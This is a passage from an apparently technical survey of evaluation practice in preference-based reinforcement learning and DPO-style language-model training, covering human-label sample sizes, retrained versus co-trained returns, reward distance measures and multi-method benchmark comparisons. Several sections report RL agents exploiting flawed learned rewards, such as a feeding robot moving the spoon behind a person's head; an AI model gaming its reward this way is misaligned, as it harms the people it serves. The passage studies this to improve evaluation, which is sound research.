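$$D = (A_{\text{human}} - B_{\text{human}}) - (A_{\text{sim}} - B_{\text{sim}})$$

D combines four averages instead of two, so its variance is twice that of an ordinary comparison, and the number of runs needed per group doubles to 31.4σ²/Δ². With a standard deviation of 0.15 between runs, detecting a change of 0.1 in the lead takes 71 runs in each of the four groups. Two of the groups use human labellers, so at 1,000 labels per run and five seconds per label, one task requires about 200 hours of labelling. Detecting a change of 0.3 takes eight runs per group, or about 22 hours of labelling.

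Nobody has run such a test on PEBBLE and its successors, but a few smaller studies compare two methods with human labels. In one, Muslimani and Taylor recruited 16 people to test SDP, the method that pre-trains the reward model on poor behaviour. Seven taught an agent to swing up a pendulum with 40 labels, and 12 taught one to balance a pole on a moving cart with 48; three people did both. Each person trained one run with SDP and one with PEBBLE. SDP did significantly better on both tasks, in either the final score or the area under the learning curve. On the cart task, it did about as well with people as with a simulated teacher.

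The participants had more help than an ordinary user would. They watched examples of good and bad behaviour and were told to prefer the clip in which the pole swung higher. This comes close to giving them the reward function in words, so they were more likely to agree with a simulated teacher. Sessions lasted 60 to 90 minutes for at most 96 comparisons. Including instructions and practice, each label took well over half a minute, compared with the three to five seconds Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed per query.

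Muslimani and Taylor also report that SDP's effectiveness did not differ significantly by gender, age or education, which they see as encouraging for real-world use. The groups were too small to support that conclusion. On the cart task, the average area under the curve was 6,248 for people with only a high-school diploma and 11,045 for those with a degree. The intervals overlap, but mainly because only three participants had no degree.

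Cheng and colleagues' backflip experiment is a second case in which a method kept its lead when people replaced the simulated teacher. RIME had beaten PEBBLE on most tasks with simulated mistakes, and it beat PEBBLE again when the five students gave the labels, though on a single task.

One method's results did depend heavily on whether the labels came from people or a program. An and colleagues compared their method, DPPO, with two versions of Preference Transformer (PT), one using the offline algorithm IQL and the other CQL. With human labels on six locomotion datasets, DPPO averaged 79, PT with IQL 68 and PT with CQL 62. With a program's labels, DPPO and PT with IQL scored about the same as before, but PT with CQL dropped sharply. DPPO led in both cases, but testing only with simulated labels would have made CQL look like a much worse choice than it was with human labels. An and colleagues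 conclude that researchers should not treat the two sources of labels as interchangeable. Surprisingly, the program's labels were harder to learn from, so replacing people with a perfect teacher doesn't always improve a method's scores.

Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 preference-learning papers from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half had tested their methods on people other than the authors. They mistakenly list RIME as untested on people and the REED paper as both tested and untested. Correcting these errors brings the share to about half. PEBBLE and its three successors, SURF, RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net, are all in the untested half, so all the evidence that any of the successors needs fewer labels than PEBBLE comes from simulated teachers.

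## Whether a high score means the reward was learned

Papers compare PEBBLE and its successors by the scores of the agent that trained while the reward model was still being learned. That agent can score well even if any other agent trained on the finished reward model would do badly. Papers use three measurements as evidence that a method has learned a reward, and these can give conflicting results.

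- Test accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons that the reward model predicts correctly. Benchmarks of reward models for language models rely largely on it.
- Co-trained return is the true return of the agent that trained alongside the reward model.
- Retrained return is the true return of a new agent that starts from scratch and trains on the finished reward model, which no longer changes.

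Suppose a delivery robot can do four things, and its teacher has labelled clips of all of them except spinning on the spot.

| Behaviour | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the parcel | 10 | 9 |
| Drop it halfway | 4 | 5 |
| Stand still | 0 | 1 |
| Spin on the spot | 0 | 12 |

The model ranks the three labelled behaviours correctly, so its test accuracy is 100%. The co-trained robot learned to deliver parcels early on, when the model still gave spinning a low value, and it now hardly tries anything else, so its true return is 10. A new robot starts by acting at random, finds that spinning earns 12 from the model and keeps spinning, so the retrained return is 0.

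A learned reward can also be useful without perfect accuracy. If the model swapped its values for dropping the parcel and standing still, and gave spinning a 0, it would get one of the three comparisons wrong, but both robots would still deliver the parcel.

### Accurate reward models that trained bad agents

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) compared the test accuracy of reward models with the return of policies retrained on them. In Reacher, a simulated arm must touch a target. In the other two tasks below, a robot either feeds a person or scratches an itch on the person's arm. Each reward model learned from 52,326 simulated comparisons, and the results are averages over three seeds.

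| Task | Test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The new agents failed because they found behaviour that the reward model wrongly rated highly, not because RL training was weak. On every task, the failing agent scored higher under the learned reward than the agent trained on the true reward did (45 against 3 in Reacher).

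In Feeding, the reward model relied on the signed distance between spoon and mouth, which becomes negative behind the head. In most recordings the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so a smaller number usually meant better feeding. The new agent kept reducing this number by moving the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In the Reacher recordings, high joint speed was correlated with slightly higher reward, and the new agent folded its arm and spun. When Tien and colleagues removed joint speeds and other irrelevant inputs from the Reacher model, the agent did much better.

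Small amounts of label noise also did damage that test accuracy did not show. The random teacher from B-Pref, which makes most of its mistakes on close pairs, mislabelled fewer than 3% of comparisons. Reward models trained on its labels were at least as accurate on the test set as those trained on perfect labels, but led to far worse behaviour.

The 52,326 comparisons are all the possible pairs among 324 recordings, so they contain less information than their number suggests. A perfect teacher could rank the recordings with at most 2,405 comparisons by inserting them into a list one at a time, as LiRE does. Tien and colleagues made the recordings by replacing between 0% and 100% of an expert's actions with random ones, so many pairs differed greatly in quality, which makes high accuracy easier to reach.

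More data and a larger network helped on one of the three tasks. Success on Feeding rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 60% with 52,326, and reached 97% in a separate experiment, probably because the reward network was larger. Success on Itch Scratching stayed near zero at every data size until the researchers gave the reward model an extra input indicating whether the robot had just scratched correctly.

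On HalfCheetah, an agent trained on a reward learned from 52,326 comparisons earned only 1,237 true points, against 3,447 for an agent trained on the true reward. Yet the agent trained on the true reward also had the higher total under the learned reward, 816 against 191, so the learned reward put the two agents in the correct order. Tien and colleagues attribute the new agent's low return to a failure of RL training, which means that retraining can make a sound reward look bad.

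PbRL methods have a safeguard that these reward models lacked, because they keep collecting preferences as the agent's behaviour changes. A teacher who saw the Reacher arm spinning would rank that behaviour low. Tien and colleagues tested this safeguard in a preliminary experiment, adding comparisons with the agent's latest behaviour across 50 rounds. The reward model's test error stayed very low, but the agent still performed poorly.

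### Training a new agent on the finished reward

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied rewards learned in the usual PbRL loop, using a method that resembles PEBBLE without the unsupervised pre-training. After each run, they froze the reward model and trained new agents on it. They call it a relearning failure when the new agents do badly.

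Every HalfCheetah run used 2,000 comparisons from a simulated teacher, but the co-trained agent's total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. Longer training raised the co-trained return and lowered the retrained return. Reporting only the co-trained return would therefore have favoured the setting that produced the least reusable reward.

McKinney and colleagues suspect the cause is the clips the teacher compared. An agent that practises for longer between rounds of questions soon runs well, so most of its clips show good running. The reward model then learns fine distinctions between good runs but little about how to get from flailing to running, which a new agent needs first. With less practice between rounds, the clips covered the whole range from bad to good.

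For each amount of practice, they trained ten reward models and five new agents on each. Agents that share a bad reward tend to fail together, so the 50 runs are not independent, and the uncertainty is closer to that of ten runs than of 50. But unlike ordinary PbRL experiments, this design can separate variation caused by different learned rewards from variation in RL training on the same reward.

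Their other main experiment used a 20-by-20 grid, split into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inside room. Across 20 seeds, some new agents did much better than their co-trained counterparts, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. The co-trained agents had rarely visited the outside room, so the reward model's values there were largely arbitrary, and some squares there had higher values than any square in the inside room.

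Averaging five reward models removed these failures, while the co-trained agents performed about the same as before. If the models' errors on an unvisited square are independent, averaging five models cuts the standard deviation of the error to 45% of a single model's, so the square is less likely to get a falsely high predicted reward. With the three models that PEBBLE uses, the standard deviation falls to 58%.

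The evidence for relearning failures is still narrow. On a smaller grid, extra practice did not harm the new agents. McKinney and colleagues warn that the remedies may not work on harder tasks. They also report that Ibarz and colleagues had already seen similar failures when they froze learned rewards in Atari games, but gave the test only half a page.

Some rewards learned from preferences train new agents well. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, tested one in a maze where the agent has to go around a wall to reach a goal. New agents trained on the learned reward averaged −5.6, close to the −5.2 of agents trained on the true reward. After the researchers moved the wall, the averages were −5.0 for the learned reward and −6.6 for the true reward. The failures in this experiment came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which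 learns rewards from demonstrations. Agents trained alongside the rewards from its two versions had returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but new agents trained on those rewards had returns of −27 and −31.

### When a good score doesn't carry over

Retraining in the original environment tests only the behaviour the reward encourages there. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C. If the learned reward ranks them A, C, B, the agent goes to A and appears to have learned the user's preferences. If something then blocks the way to A, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice.

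Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, show a similar problem with the two most common kinds of measure in human-robot interaction. Some papers compare the learned reward parameters with the user's true ones, and others calculate how much true reward the resulting behaviour earns. In their example, a robot drives to a goal along a smooth curve, and the user dislikes long paths and jerky motion equally. The table compares two imperfect estimates of the user's weights. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true weights, so 1 is a perfect match.

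| Weights on length and jerk | Alignment | True reward, first goal | True reward, second goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| User: 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | −5.84 | −3.39 |
| Estimate A: 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.98 | −5.92 | −3.56 |
| Estimate B: 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.98 | −6.36 | −3.39 |

A and B have equal alignment scores, although A leads to a better path to the first goal. If we chose between them by true reward on that journey, we would choose A, but that would be the wrong choice for the next journey, where B's path is as good as the user's own. This happens because a small change in the weights can either leave the best path unchanged or switch it to a different one.

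Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that in the worst case the loss can be unlimited even when alignment is very close to 1, and that a nearly perfect score in training guarantees nothing about a new situation. In their simulations, the average correlation between the true reward earned in training and in new situations was 0.44 for path planning, 0.48 for driving and 0.80 for a robot serving drinks. They drew the estimated weights at random instead of learning them, so these figures describe the measures rather than any particular learning method.

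### What a low test error guarantees

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) study regret, the true return that an agent loses by following the learned reward instead of the true one. They divide this loss by the difference between the best and worst possible returns, so 0 is ideal and 1 is the worst case (*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, 2026). They prove that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed test error, however small, some realistic data distributions allow high regret.

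A simplified version of the delivery robot shows how both can be true. Suppose the reward model is exactly right about everything except spinning. Delivery is worth 10 and spinning 0, so the robot spins only if the model overrates spinning by more than 10. If spinning makes up 1% of the test data, an error that large would add more than 0.1 to the average error, so an average error below 0.1 guarantees that the robot delivers.

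A model with an average error of 0.05 can still overrate spinning by more than 10 if spinning makes up less than 0.5% of the data. The acceptable error therefore depends on how well the data cover the behaviour an agent might exploit, and a test accuracy of 97% doesn't measure that coverage.

RL makes errors in the reward model worse because it searches for the behaviour the model scores most highly, including behaviour it overrates. The agent's behaviour then moves away from the data researchers used to measure the error, a change called distribution shift. For example, if the model overrates spinning, the trained robot might spin all the time, even though spinning made up only 0.1% of the test data.

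Fluri and colleagues prove that similar problems persist even when training penalises the agent for moving away from the data, as RLHF does with its penalty for leaving the reference model. Tien and colleagues tried such a penalty, using a network that estimated how far the agent had strayed from the reward model's training data. Performance got worse, apparently because the agent learned to exploit the penalty as well.

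These are worst-case results, so they don't show how often a reward model with a low test error fails. Distribution shift is also only one cause of failure. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a three-state example in which the learned reward matches each state's long-term value instead of its immediate reward. It proves that an agent maximising this learned reward can earn −1 per step on average when a positive average was possible. The Breakout labellers who rewarded hitting the ball may have made a similar mistake by treating a means of scoring as the goal.

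### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Researchers can also compare the learned reward with the true one directly, without training an agent. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because rewards with very different numbers can lead to the same behaviour. Doubling every reward changes nothing, and neither does potential shaping, which adds

$$\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Here Φ can be any function that gives each state a number. Without discounting (γ = 1), a robot might gain 5 points on entering a room and lose them on leaving, so wandering in and out earns nothing extra.

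Gleave and colleagues' measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first removes shaping by subtracting averages over many possible transitions. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards and converts it to a distance:

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, and opposite rewards have a distance of 1. A small distance limits the regret of the best policy for the learned reward, as long as the transitions used for the comparison cover what that policy does.

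Tien and colleagues calculated EPIC distances from the true reward for a small and a large reward network. On the reward model's training data, the large network was closer (0.21 against 0.23), but on the behaviour that agents produced after RL, it was further away (0.71 against 0.60). EPIC can therefore mislead researchers in the same way as test accuracy if they calculate it on the wrong data.

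EPIC also evaluates rewards on impossible transitions, such as a robot jumping across a room in one step. This helps if the environment might change, but a learned reward's values for such transitions are mostly arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) proposes DARD, which uses a model of the environment to keep the comparison close to possible transitions.

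In one version of Reacher, agents trained on a preference-learned reward scored 33, while agents trained on a reward fitted directly to numerical labels scored 82. The distance measure EPIC rated the preference-learned reward as slightly closer to the true reward than the fitted one, while another measure, DARD, correctly rated it as further away. DARD needs an accurate model of the environment and assumes that the environment won't change. It also works badly when all the actions available in a situation earn almost the same reward, because noise then dominates the comparison.

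The distances in *STARC* (Standardised Reward Comparison; Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) have the strongest guarantees. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way, whereas EPIC can assign such rewards a positive distance. A STARC distance also gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret. In small random environments, STARC's correlation with regret was 0.86, compared with 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD.

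STARC distances are harder to estimate in larger environments. In Reacher, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, although the real distance is 0. The estimated distance for the reversed reward was 1.71. Skalse and colleagues attribute the inflated values to sampling noise and note that the ranking was still correct.

All three distances need the true reward or a good substitute, so they are mainly useful for benchmarks. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which needs only a person's preferences between recordings. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how similarly two sources rank the same recordings. The paper lists the need for human preferences as the coefficient's main drawback.

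*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) used this coefficient to compare rewards learned by PEBBLE and two later methods with the true reward.

| Task | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Cheetah-run | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Humanoid-stand | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

The later methods learned a better reward on Walker-walk and a worse one on the other two tasks. But the recordings came from training, so the coefficient doesn't measure how the rewards would score unfamiliar behaviour.

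### Labels for one agent or for many

A claim that 1,000 labels are enough usually means enough to train one agent in one environment with one RL algorithm. Suppose method A needs 500 labels per run but learns a reward that no other agent can use, while method B needs 1,000 labels and learns a reusable one. Method A needs fewer labels for a single agent, but training three agents takes 1,500 labels with A and 1,000 with B.

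Some ways of using fewer labels could make a reward less reusable. QPA collects labels only on the agent's recent behaviour, which helps that agent but gives the reward model fewer examples of anything else. McKinney and colleagues' HalfCheetah results suggest that this could hurt a new agent trained on that reward. SDP might have the opposite effect, because it trains the reward model to give low reward to random behaviour, which is how a new agent starts. Retraining would test both guesses, and it needs computing time but no further labels.

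Training a new agent to test a reward can take too much computing time. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) avoids training agents for this reason and instead scores rewards by how they rank recordings. Offline PbRL papers train a new agent on the finished reward, but this is a weak test on D4RL, where agents often do well even with a constant reward.

Many users may not need a reusable reward. Someone who wants one robot to do one job can keep the co-trained agent and throw the reward model away. McKinney and colleagues accept this for an agent that only has to work passably well in its training environment, but they would call the method preference-based policy learning instead of reward learning. The co-trained return is the right measure for that user, and PEBBLE's large lead over Preference PPO on robot-arm tasks is just as valuable even if the reward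 model is useless afterwards. A user who expects to change the robot, its surroundings or the RL algorithm also needs the retrained return.

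## Controlled comparisons of preference methods for language models

DPO's role in language model research is much like PEBBLE's in simulated robotics. More than 20 later methods modify DPO, and the papers that introduce them usually report an improvement. But each paper tends to use its own models, data and settings, so when several methods are reported to beat DPO, readers can't tell which is best. Two studies published in 2026 compared many of these methods using the same training pipeline.

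### How the successors change the loss

The DPO loss contains a log-ratio for the preferred answer w and another for the rejected answer l. Their difference, m, measures how much further training has moved the model towards w than towards l, so the loss can be written as

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta m)$$

This loss keeps falling as m grows, however large the gap already is. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) gives m a target instead:

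$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(m - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With a β of 0.1 the target is 5, and IPO penalises a gap of 8 as much as a gap of 2. Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) drops the reference model. It compares s, the average log-probability per token (a token is a word or part of a word), and asks for a margin of γ:

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta s(w) - \beta s(l) - \gamma\big)$$

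Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) also drops the reference model. It compares the odds of the two answers and adds a term for imitating the preferred one:

$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p(w) - \lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p(w)}{1-p(w)} - \log\frac{p(l)}{1-p(l)}\right)$$

Here p is e^s, a typical probability per token, and λ sets the weight of the comparison.

### Eight methods in one pipeline

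In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2026), Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues compared DPO, IPO, SimPO, ORPO and four other methods. In the main experiments they fine-tuned each base model on about 208,000 example conversations, then trained it with each method on the same 61,000 preference pairs. They tried at least six values of β per method, usually with four learning rates, and reported the best combination.

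A paper that compared DPO with the original version of ORPO would have found a large difference, but most of it disappears when both methods follow a separate fine-tuning stage. ORPO's inventors meant it to replace that stage. Used that way on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, it scored 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2, against 23.4% for DPO. When the researchers fine-tuned the model first and kept only ORPO's comparison term, ORPO scored 24.1%. In the main experiments, adding a tunable parameter, β, to that term gained another 3.5 points. AlpacaEval 2 and ArenaHard both use an AI judge, and their validity is a separate question.

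The table shows the tuned results. The first three score columns are for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the last is for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on six mathematics tests.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, best setting | AlpacaEval 2, best three settings | ArenaHard, with confidence interval | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.8 | 26.2 ± 0.7 | 19.0 (17.1–20.8) | 32.8 ± 0.4 |
| IPO | 28.2 | 27.1 ± 1.0 | 19.1 (17.5–20.6) | 32.3 ± 0.3 |
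| SimPO | 27.7 | 27.0 ± 0.7 | 21.5 (19.6–23.4) | 31.5 ± 0.1 |
| ORPO | 28.3 | 25.7 ± 2.3 | 20.9 (18.9–22.9) | 32.8 ± 0.7 |
| APO-Zero | 23.2 | 22.5 ± 0.6 | 17.3 (15.5–19.1) | 30.8 ± 0.1 |
| NCA | 23.2 | 22.5 ± 0.6 | 15.1 (13.6–16.7) | 30.8 ± 0.2 |
| Cal-DPO | 23.2 | 22.8 ± 0.4 | 15.2 (13.7–16.8) | 31.0 ± 0.3 |
| ASFT | 20.8 | 20.3 ± 0.6 | 13.5 (11.9–15.0) | 30.8 ± 0.1 |

The scores in the first column have a standard error of about 0.8 points. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that after tuning, the other methods do about as well as DPO or worse, and the first four rows fit that conclusion. ORPO has the highest score of the four with its best setting but the lowest when averaged over its best three settings, so its 1.4-point lead over DPO depends on a single good run.

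The first four methods don't always score about the same, however. With a Mistral model, IPO scored slightly higher than SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 (24.5 against 23.1), but SimPO scored much higher on ArenaHard (22.3 against 15.9), so a researcher's choice between them would depend on which test they trusted.

### Pairwise and pointwise losses

The clearest difference in the table is between the first four methods and the last four. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO's comparison term are pairwise, which means they depend only on the difference between two answers' scores. The other four are pointwise, which means they raise the preferred answer's score and lower the rejected answer's score separately, whatever the gap between them.

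Suppose the scores are 6 for the preferred answer and 4 for the rejected one. A pairwise logistic loss is −log σ(2), or 0.13. ASFT's pointwise loss is −log σ(6) − log σ(−4), or 4.02, nearly all of it because the rejected answer's score is above zero. If the scores were 1 and −1, the pairwise loss would still be 0.13, but the pointwise loss would fall to 0.63. Pointwise training therefore shifts both scores down, even though the model already ranks the answers correctly.

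Every pairwise method beat every pointwise one on all three tests in the table, and the same happened with Mistral. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight methods, and only one picks the top four, so a permutation test gives p = 1/70, or 0.014, the smallest value it can produce.

Luck in choosing settings is unlikely to explain this. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the researchers tested only seven combinations of settings for SimPO, because they tried a single learning rate. They tested 18 each for DPO and IPO, and between 24 and 36 for the pointwise methods. Picking the best of many noisy scores should therefore have helped the pointwise methods most.

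ORPO and ASFT are the cleanest comparison. In this pipeline they calculate the same score for each answer and differ only in the loss, which is pairwise in ORPO and pointwise in ASFT. ORPO leads by 7.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 2.0 on maths. Gorbatovski and colleagues built two more matched pairs from other published scores. In both, the pairwise version scored higher on maths, by 2.4 and 0.9 points with the 14-billion-parameter model.

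The advantage was small or absent in some tests. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the average gap on AlpacaEval 2 was only half a point. When that model was trained to summarise online posts, every method except ASFT won between 90% and 93% of comparisons, and a pointwise method scored highest. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that shifting the scores uses up some of a model's capacity. This would matter most for tasks of medium difficulty, where a model has enough capacity to make the shift but not enough left for the hard pairs.

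In experiments on tiny networks, averaged over 1,000 seeds, pairwise losses did better in a network with three hidden units when some prompts had higher scores than others for both answers. The difference disappeared in networks with more than four hidden units, and also when the prompts had no such bias. The results show that this bias can give pairwise losses an advantage, but a network with three hidden units is very different from a language model.

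The researchers trained each combination once, so none of the error figures includes variation between training runs. The AlpacaEval and ArenaHard errors reflect uncertainty in the evaluation, and the maths figures seem to come from sampling a finished model's answers with four seeds. Gaps of one or two points between DPO and the methods closest to it could therefore easily change if the models were retrained.

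### Similar peaks, different sensitivity

An earlier comparison, *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2024), also found that the best models from each method were about equally good. The researchers trained the same starting model to be safe and helpful with each of three methods: DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, their own version of DPO that adjusts for answer length. They scored the answers with one reward model. Answers from the best SimPO model beat those from the best DPO model 51% of the time and lost 48% of the time.

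They argue that most users won't get the best score, since few can run a search that took 86,000 GPU-hours. They therefore also compared the models at the 75th percentile of each method's results, which someone trying a few settings is more likely to reach. At that level, DPO's answers beat SimPO's only 44% of the time.

This supports SimPO as the safer choice, but only within the range of settings they tried. Their lowest β for DPO was 0.01. Gorbatovski and colleagues later found that DPO's best values for chat were between 0.003 and 0.01, and they describe methods with a reference model as generally more stable. A method can look sensitive because a search covers too many unsuitable values, so a claim that one method is more robust than another should state the range of settings tested.

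### Twenty variants with five seeds each

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports about 240 training runs with Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes. In the largest experiment, Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 variants, repeating the training with five seeds for each method, and tested the resulting models on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. The table shows seven of the 20 methods.

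| Method | Accuracy (%) | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 ± 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6 ± 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| SPPO | 52.6 ± 1.5 | +2.8 | 0.052 |
| IPO | 52.4 ± 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| DPO | 49.8 ± 2.3 | – | – |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 ± 5.1 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2 ± 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

ORPO's p-value would normally count as significant, but Li made 19 comparisons with DPO. If no variant differed from DPO and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. To account for this, the Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/19, or 0.0026. Only SimPO differs significantly from DPO at that threshold, and it performs worse. Li concludes that changing the loss function brings negligible gains and that practitioners can safely use DPO.

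The experiment is too small to support that conclusion. With five runs per method and a significance threshold of 0.0026, the sample-size formula used earlier for seeds gives a detectable gap of about 2.4 standard deviations. This rises to about 3.4 because the standard deviation is estimated from five runs. DPO's standard deviation is 2.3 points, so a variant would need a true lead of nearly 8 points to have an 80% chance of passing. Li states that the design has 80% power for effects of 0.8 standard deviations, but its power for such effects is about 20% before the correction for multiple comparisons and only 2–3% after it.

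ORPO's lead of 4.1 points could therefore be real and still miss the threshold. Its ordinary 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 7 points. With the Bonferroni correction, the interval runs from about 2 points worse than DPO to 10 points better. Detecting a true gap of this size at the corrected threshold would take about 12 seeds per method, and a 2-point gap about 40.

Bonferroni is also a strict correction, designed to avoid even one false alarm. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it accepts. With that limit at 5%, SimPO is still the only method that differs from DPO. At 10%, ORPO and DPOP count as better than DPO and AlphaPO as worse. The finding of "no winners" therefore depends on the correction and the limit chosen, and it is not evidence that the variants are equivalent.

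### Settings and training data in Li's experiment

Li used untuned default settings for every variant, which may explain SimPO's failure. SimPO's loss sets a target gap of γ/β between the average log-probabilities of the two answers. SimPO's inventors recommend a ratio of 0.5, according to Gorbatovski and colleagues, but Li's settings (γ = 0.5 and β = 0.1) give a ratio of 5. To reach that gap, a typical token in the preferred answer would have to be about 150 times as probable as one in the rejected answer.

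Li's β of 0.1 was more suitable for DPO than for SimPO. In the maths experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues, DPO did best with the same β on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, while SimPO did best with a β of 20, which is 200 times as large. The 11.5-point deficit is therefore strong evidence against SimPO with Li's settings but only weak evidence against SimPO in general.

ORPO may also lead simply because it imitates good solutions, and not because it has a better way of comparing answers. Its loss includes an imitation term similar to the one in ordinary fine-tuning, while DPO's does not. In the same set-up, ordinary fine-tuning on correct solutions reached 54.4% without any preference pairs.

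The data also limit what we can conclude from the experiment about human preferences. Li made the preference pairs from the model's own attempts at 7,473 GSM8K training problems. The results therefore show how well each loss trains a model to do school mathematics, and a method that does this badly might still be good at learning which of two chatbot answers people like. Even within mathematics, five methods whose GSM8K scores spanned 19 points all scored between 26.5% and 27.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

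### Repeats that repeated nothing

Li discovered after the main experiments that changing the seed often had no effect on the results. When a model trains on several processors, DistributedSampler, a component of the PyTorch software library, sets the order of the training examples. It has its own seed, 0 by default, and Li's code never passed it the seed of the run. The models also started from the same pretrained weights, so with the data in the same order, nothing random differed between runs. Three DPO runs with seeds 42, 123 and 456 all scored exactly 51.18%.

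After correcting the error, Li retrained five methods at this size with three seeds each. DPO scored 49.6%, 49.4% and 48.2%, all below the original figure. SimPO dropped from 43.4% to an average of 38.7%. The ranking of the five methods stayed the same, but the original scores did not vary between runs, which had made single runs look perfectly reliable.

The error may also affect the 20-variant experiment. Li reports that 12 of the variants ended training with identical losses for all five seeds, apparently because of the same problem. Identical models should give identical answers, since the test always takes the model's most probable next token. Yet the reported standard deviation is above zero for every variant. The two reports can't both be right if they describe the same runs. The p-values depend on those standard deviations.

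Researchers can easily check for this problem by seeing whether runs with different seeds produce different losses. Li suspects the same error affects other studies.

### When the score depends on how software reads the answer

Li found that SimPO, the worst method on small models, came first with 7 billion parameters, scoring 85.8% against 83.9% for DPO. Li reports a standard deviation of 0.0 for both scores, a sign of the seed error, so each is in effect the result of a single run. With 1,319 test problems, sampling error alone gives the difference between two such scores a standard error of about 1.4 points.

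The result also depends on how the scoring software finds the model's answer. Strict matching accepts only an answer in the required format, while flexible matching searches the text for a number. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and the results at 3 billion parameters predate Li's correction of the seed error.

| Model size | Method | Strict matching | Flexible matching |
|---|---|---|---|
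| 3 billion | Before training | 10.7 | 62.9 |
| 3 billion | Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.0 | 44.3 |
| 3 billion | DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 |
| 3 billion | SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 |
| 7 billion | Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| 7 billion | DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| 7 billion | IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| 7 billion | KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| 7 billion | SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |

With flexible matching, SimPO falls from first to fourth of the five methods at 7 billion parameters. Li acknowledges that formatting contributes to the reversal. Flexible matching can also pick up the wrong number, but a ranking that changes with the matching rule is weak evidence of which method teaches mathematics best.

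The results for the 3-billion-parameter model are more worrying. DPO raised its score by about 6 points under strict matching but lowered it by 20 points under flexible matching. Before DPO, the model could solve most of the problems but rarely wrote its answers in the required format.

A 2025 critique of seven widely shared papers on RL for reasoning found a similar problem. Some of the papers reported that models improved after training with random rewards or with no outside reward. The papers mostly concern RL with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether the final answer is correct, so the critique is not direct evidence about preference methods. It compared each paper's score for the untrained model with scores from the model's developers or from standardised evaluations. In most of the papers, the untrained model's score was much too low, and in several, the trained model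 scored below the developers' or standardised score for the untrained one. Better prompts, sampling settings and answer matching could have produced the same improvement without any training.

One dispute concerned how a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model built for mathematics scored before training. *Spurious Rewards* put the score at 49%, while the critique used 64%. A reader objected that Qwen's developers had reported only 55%. The critics replied that this figure was for the full MATH test, while the paper used a 500-problem subset, on which three other evaluations had found about 64%.

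The same reader's stronger objection was that a better evaluation might also add 15 points to the trained model's score, so the gain from training would survive. The critics agreed that both models should be evaluated in the same way, but said that, as far as they knew, the trained models had not been released. The critique therefore shows that the published evidence for these gains was inadequate, but it does not show that the gains were false. In Li's 3-billion-parameter runs, where both measurements exist for the same models, the gain did not survive.

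### A gain tested on new seeds

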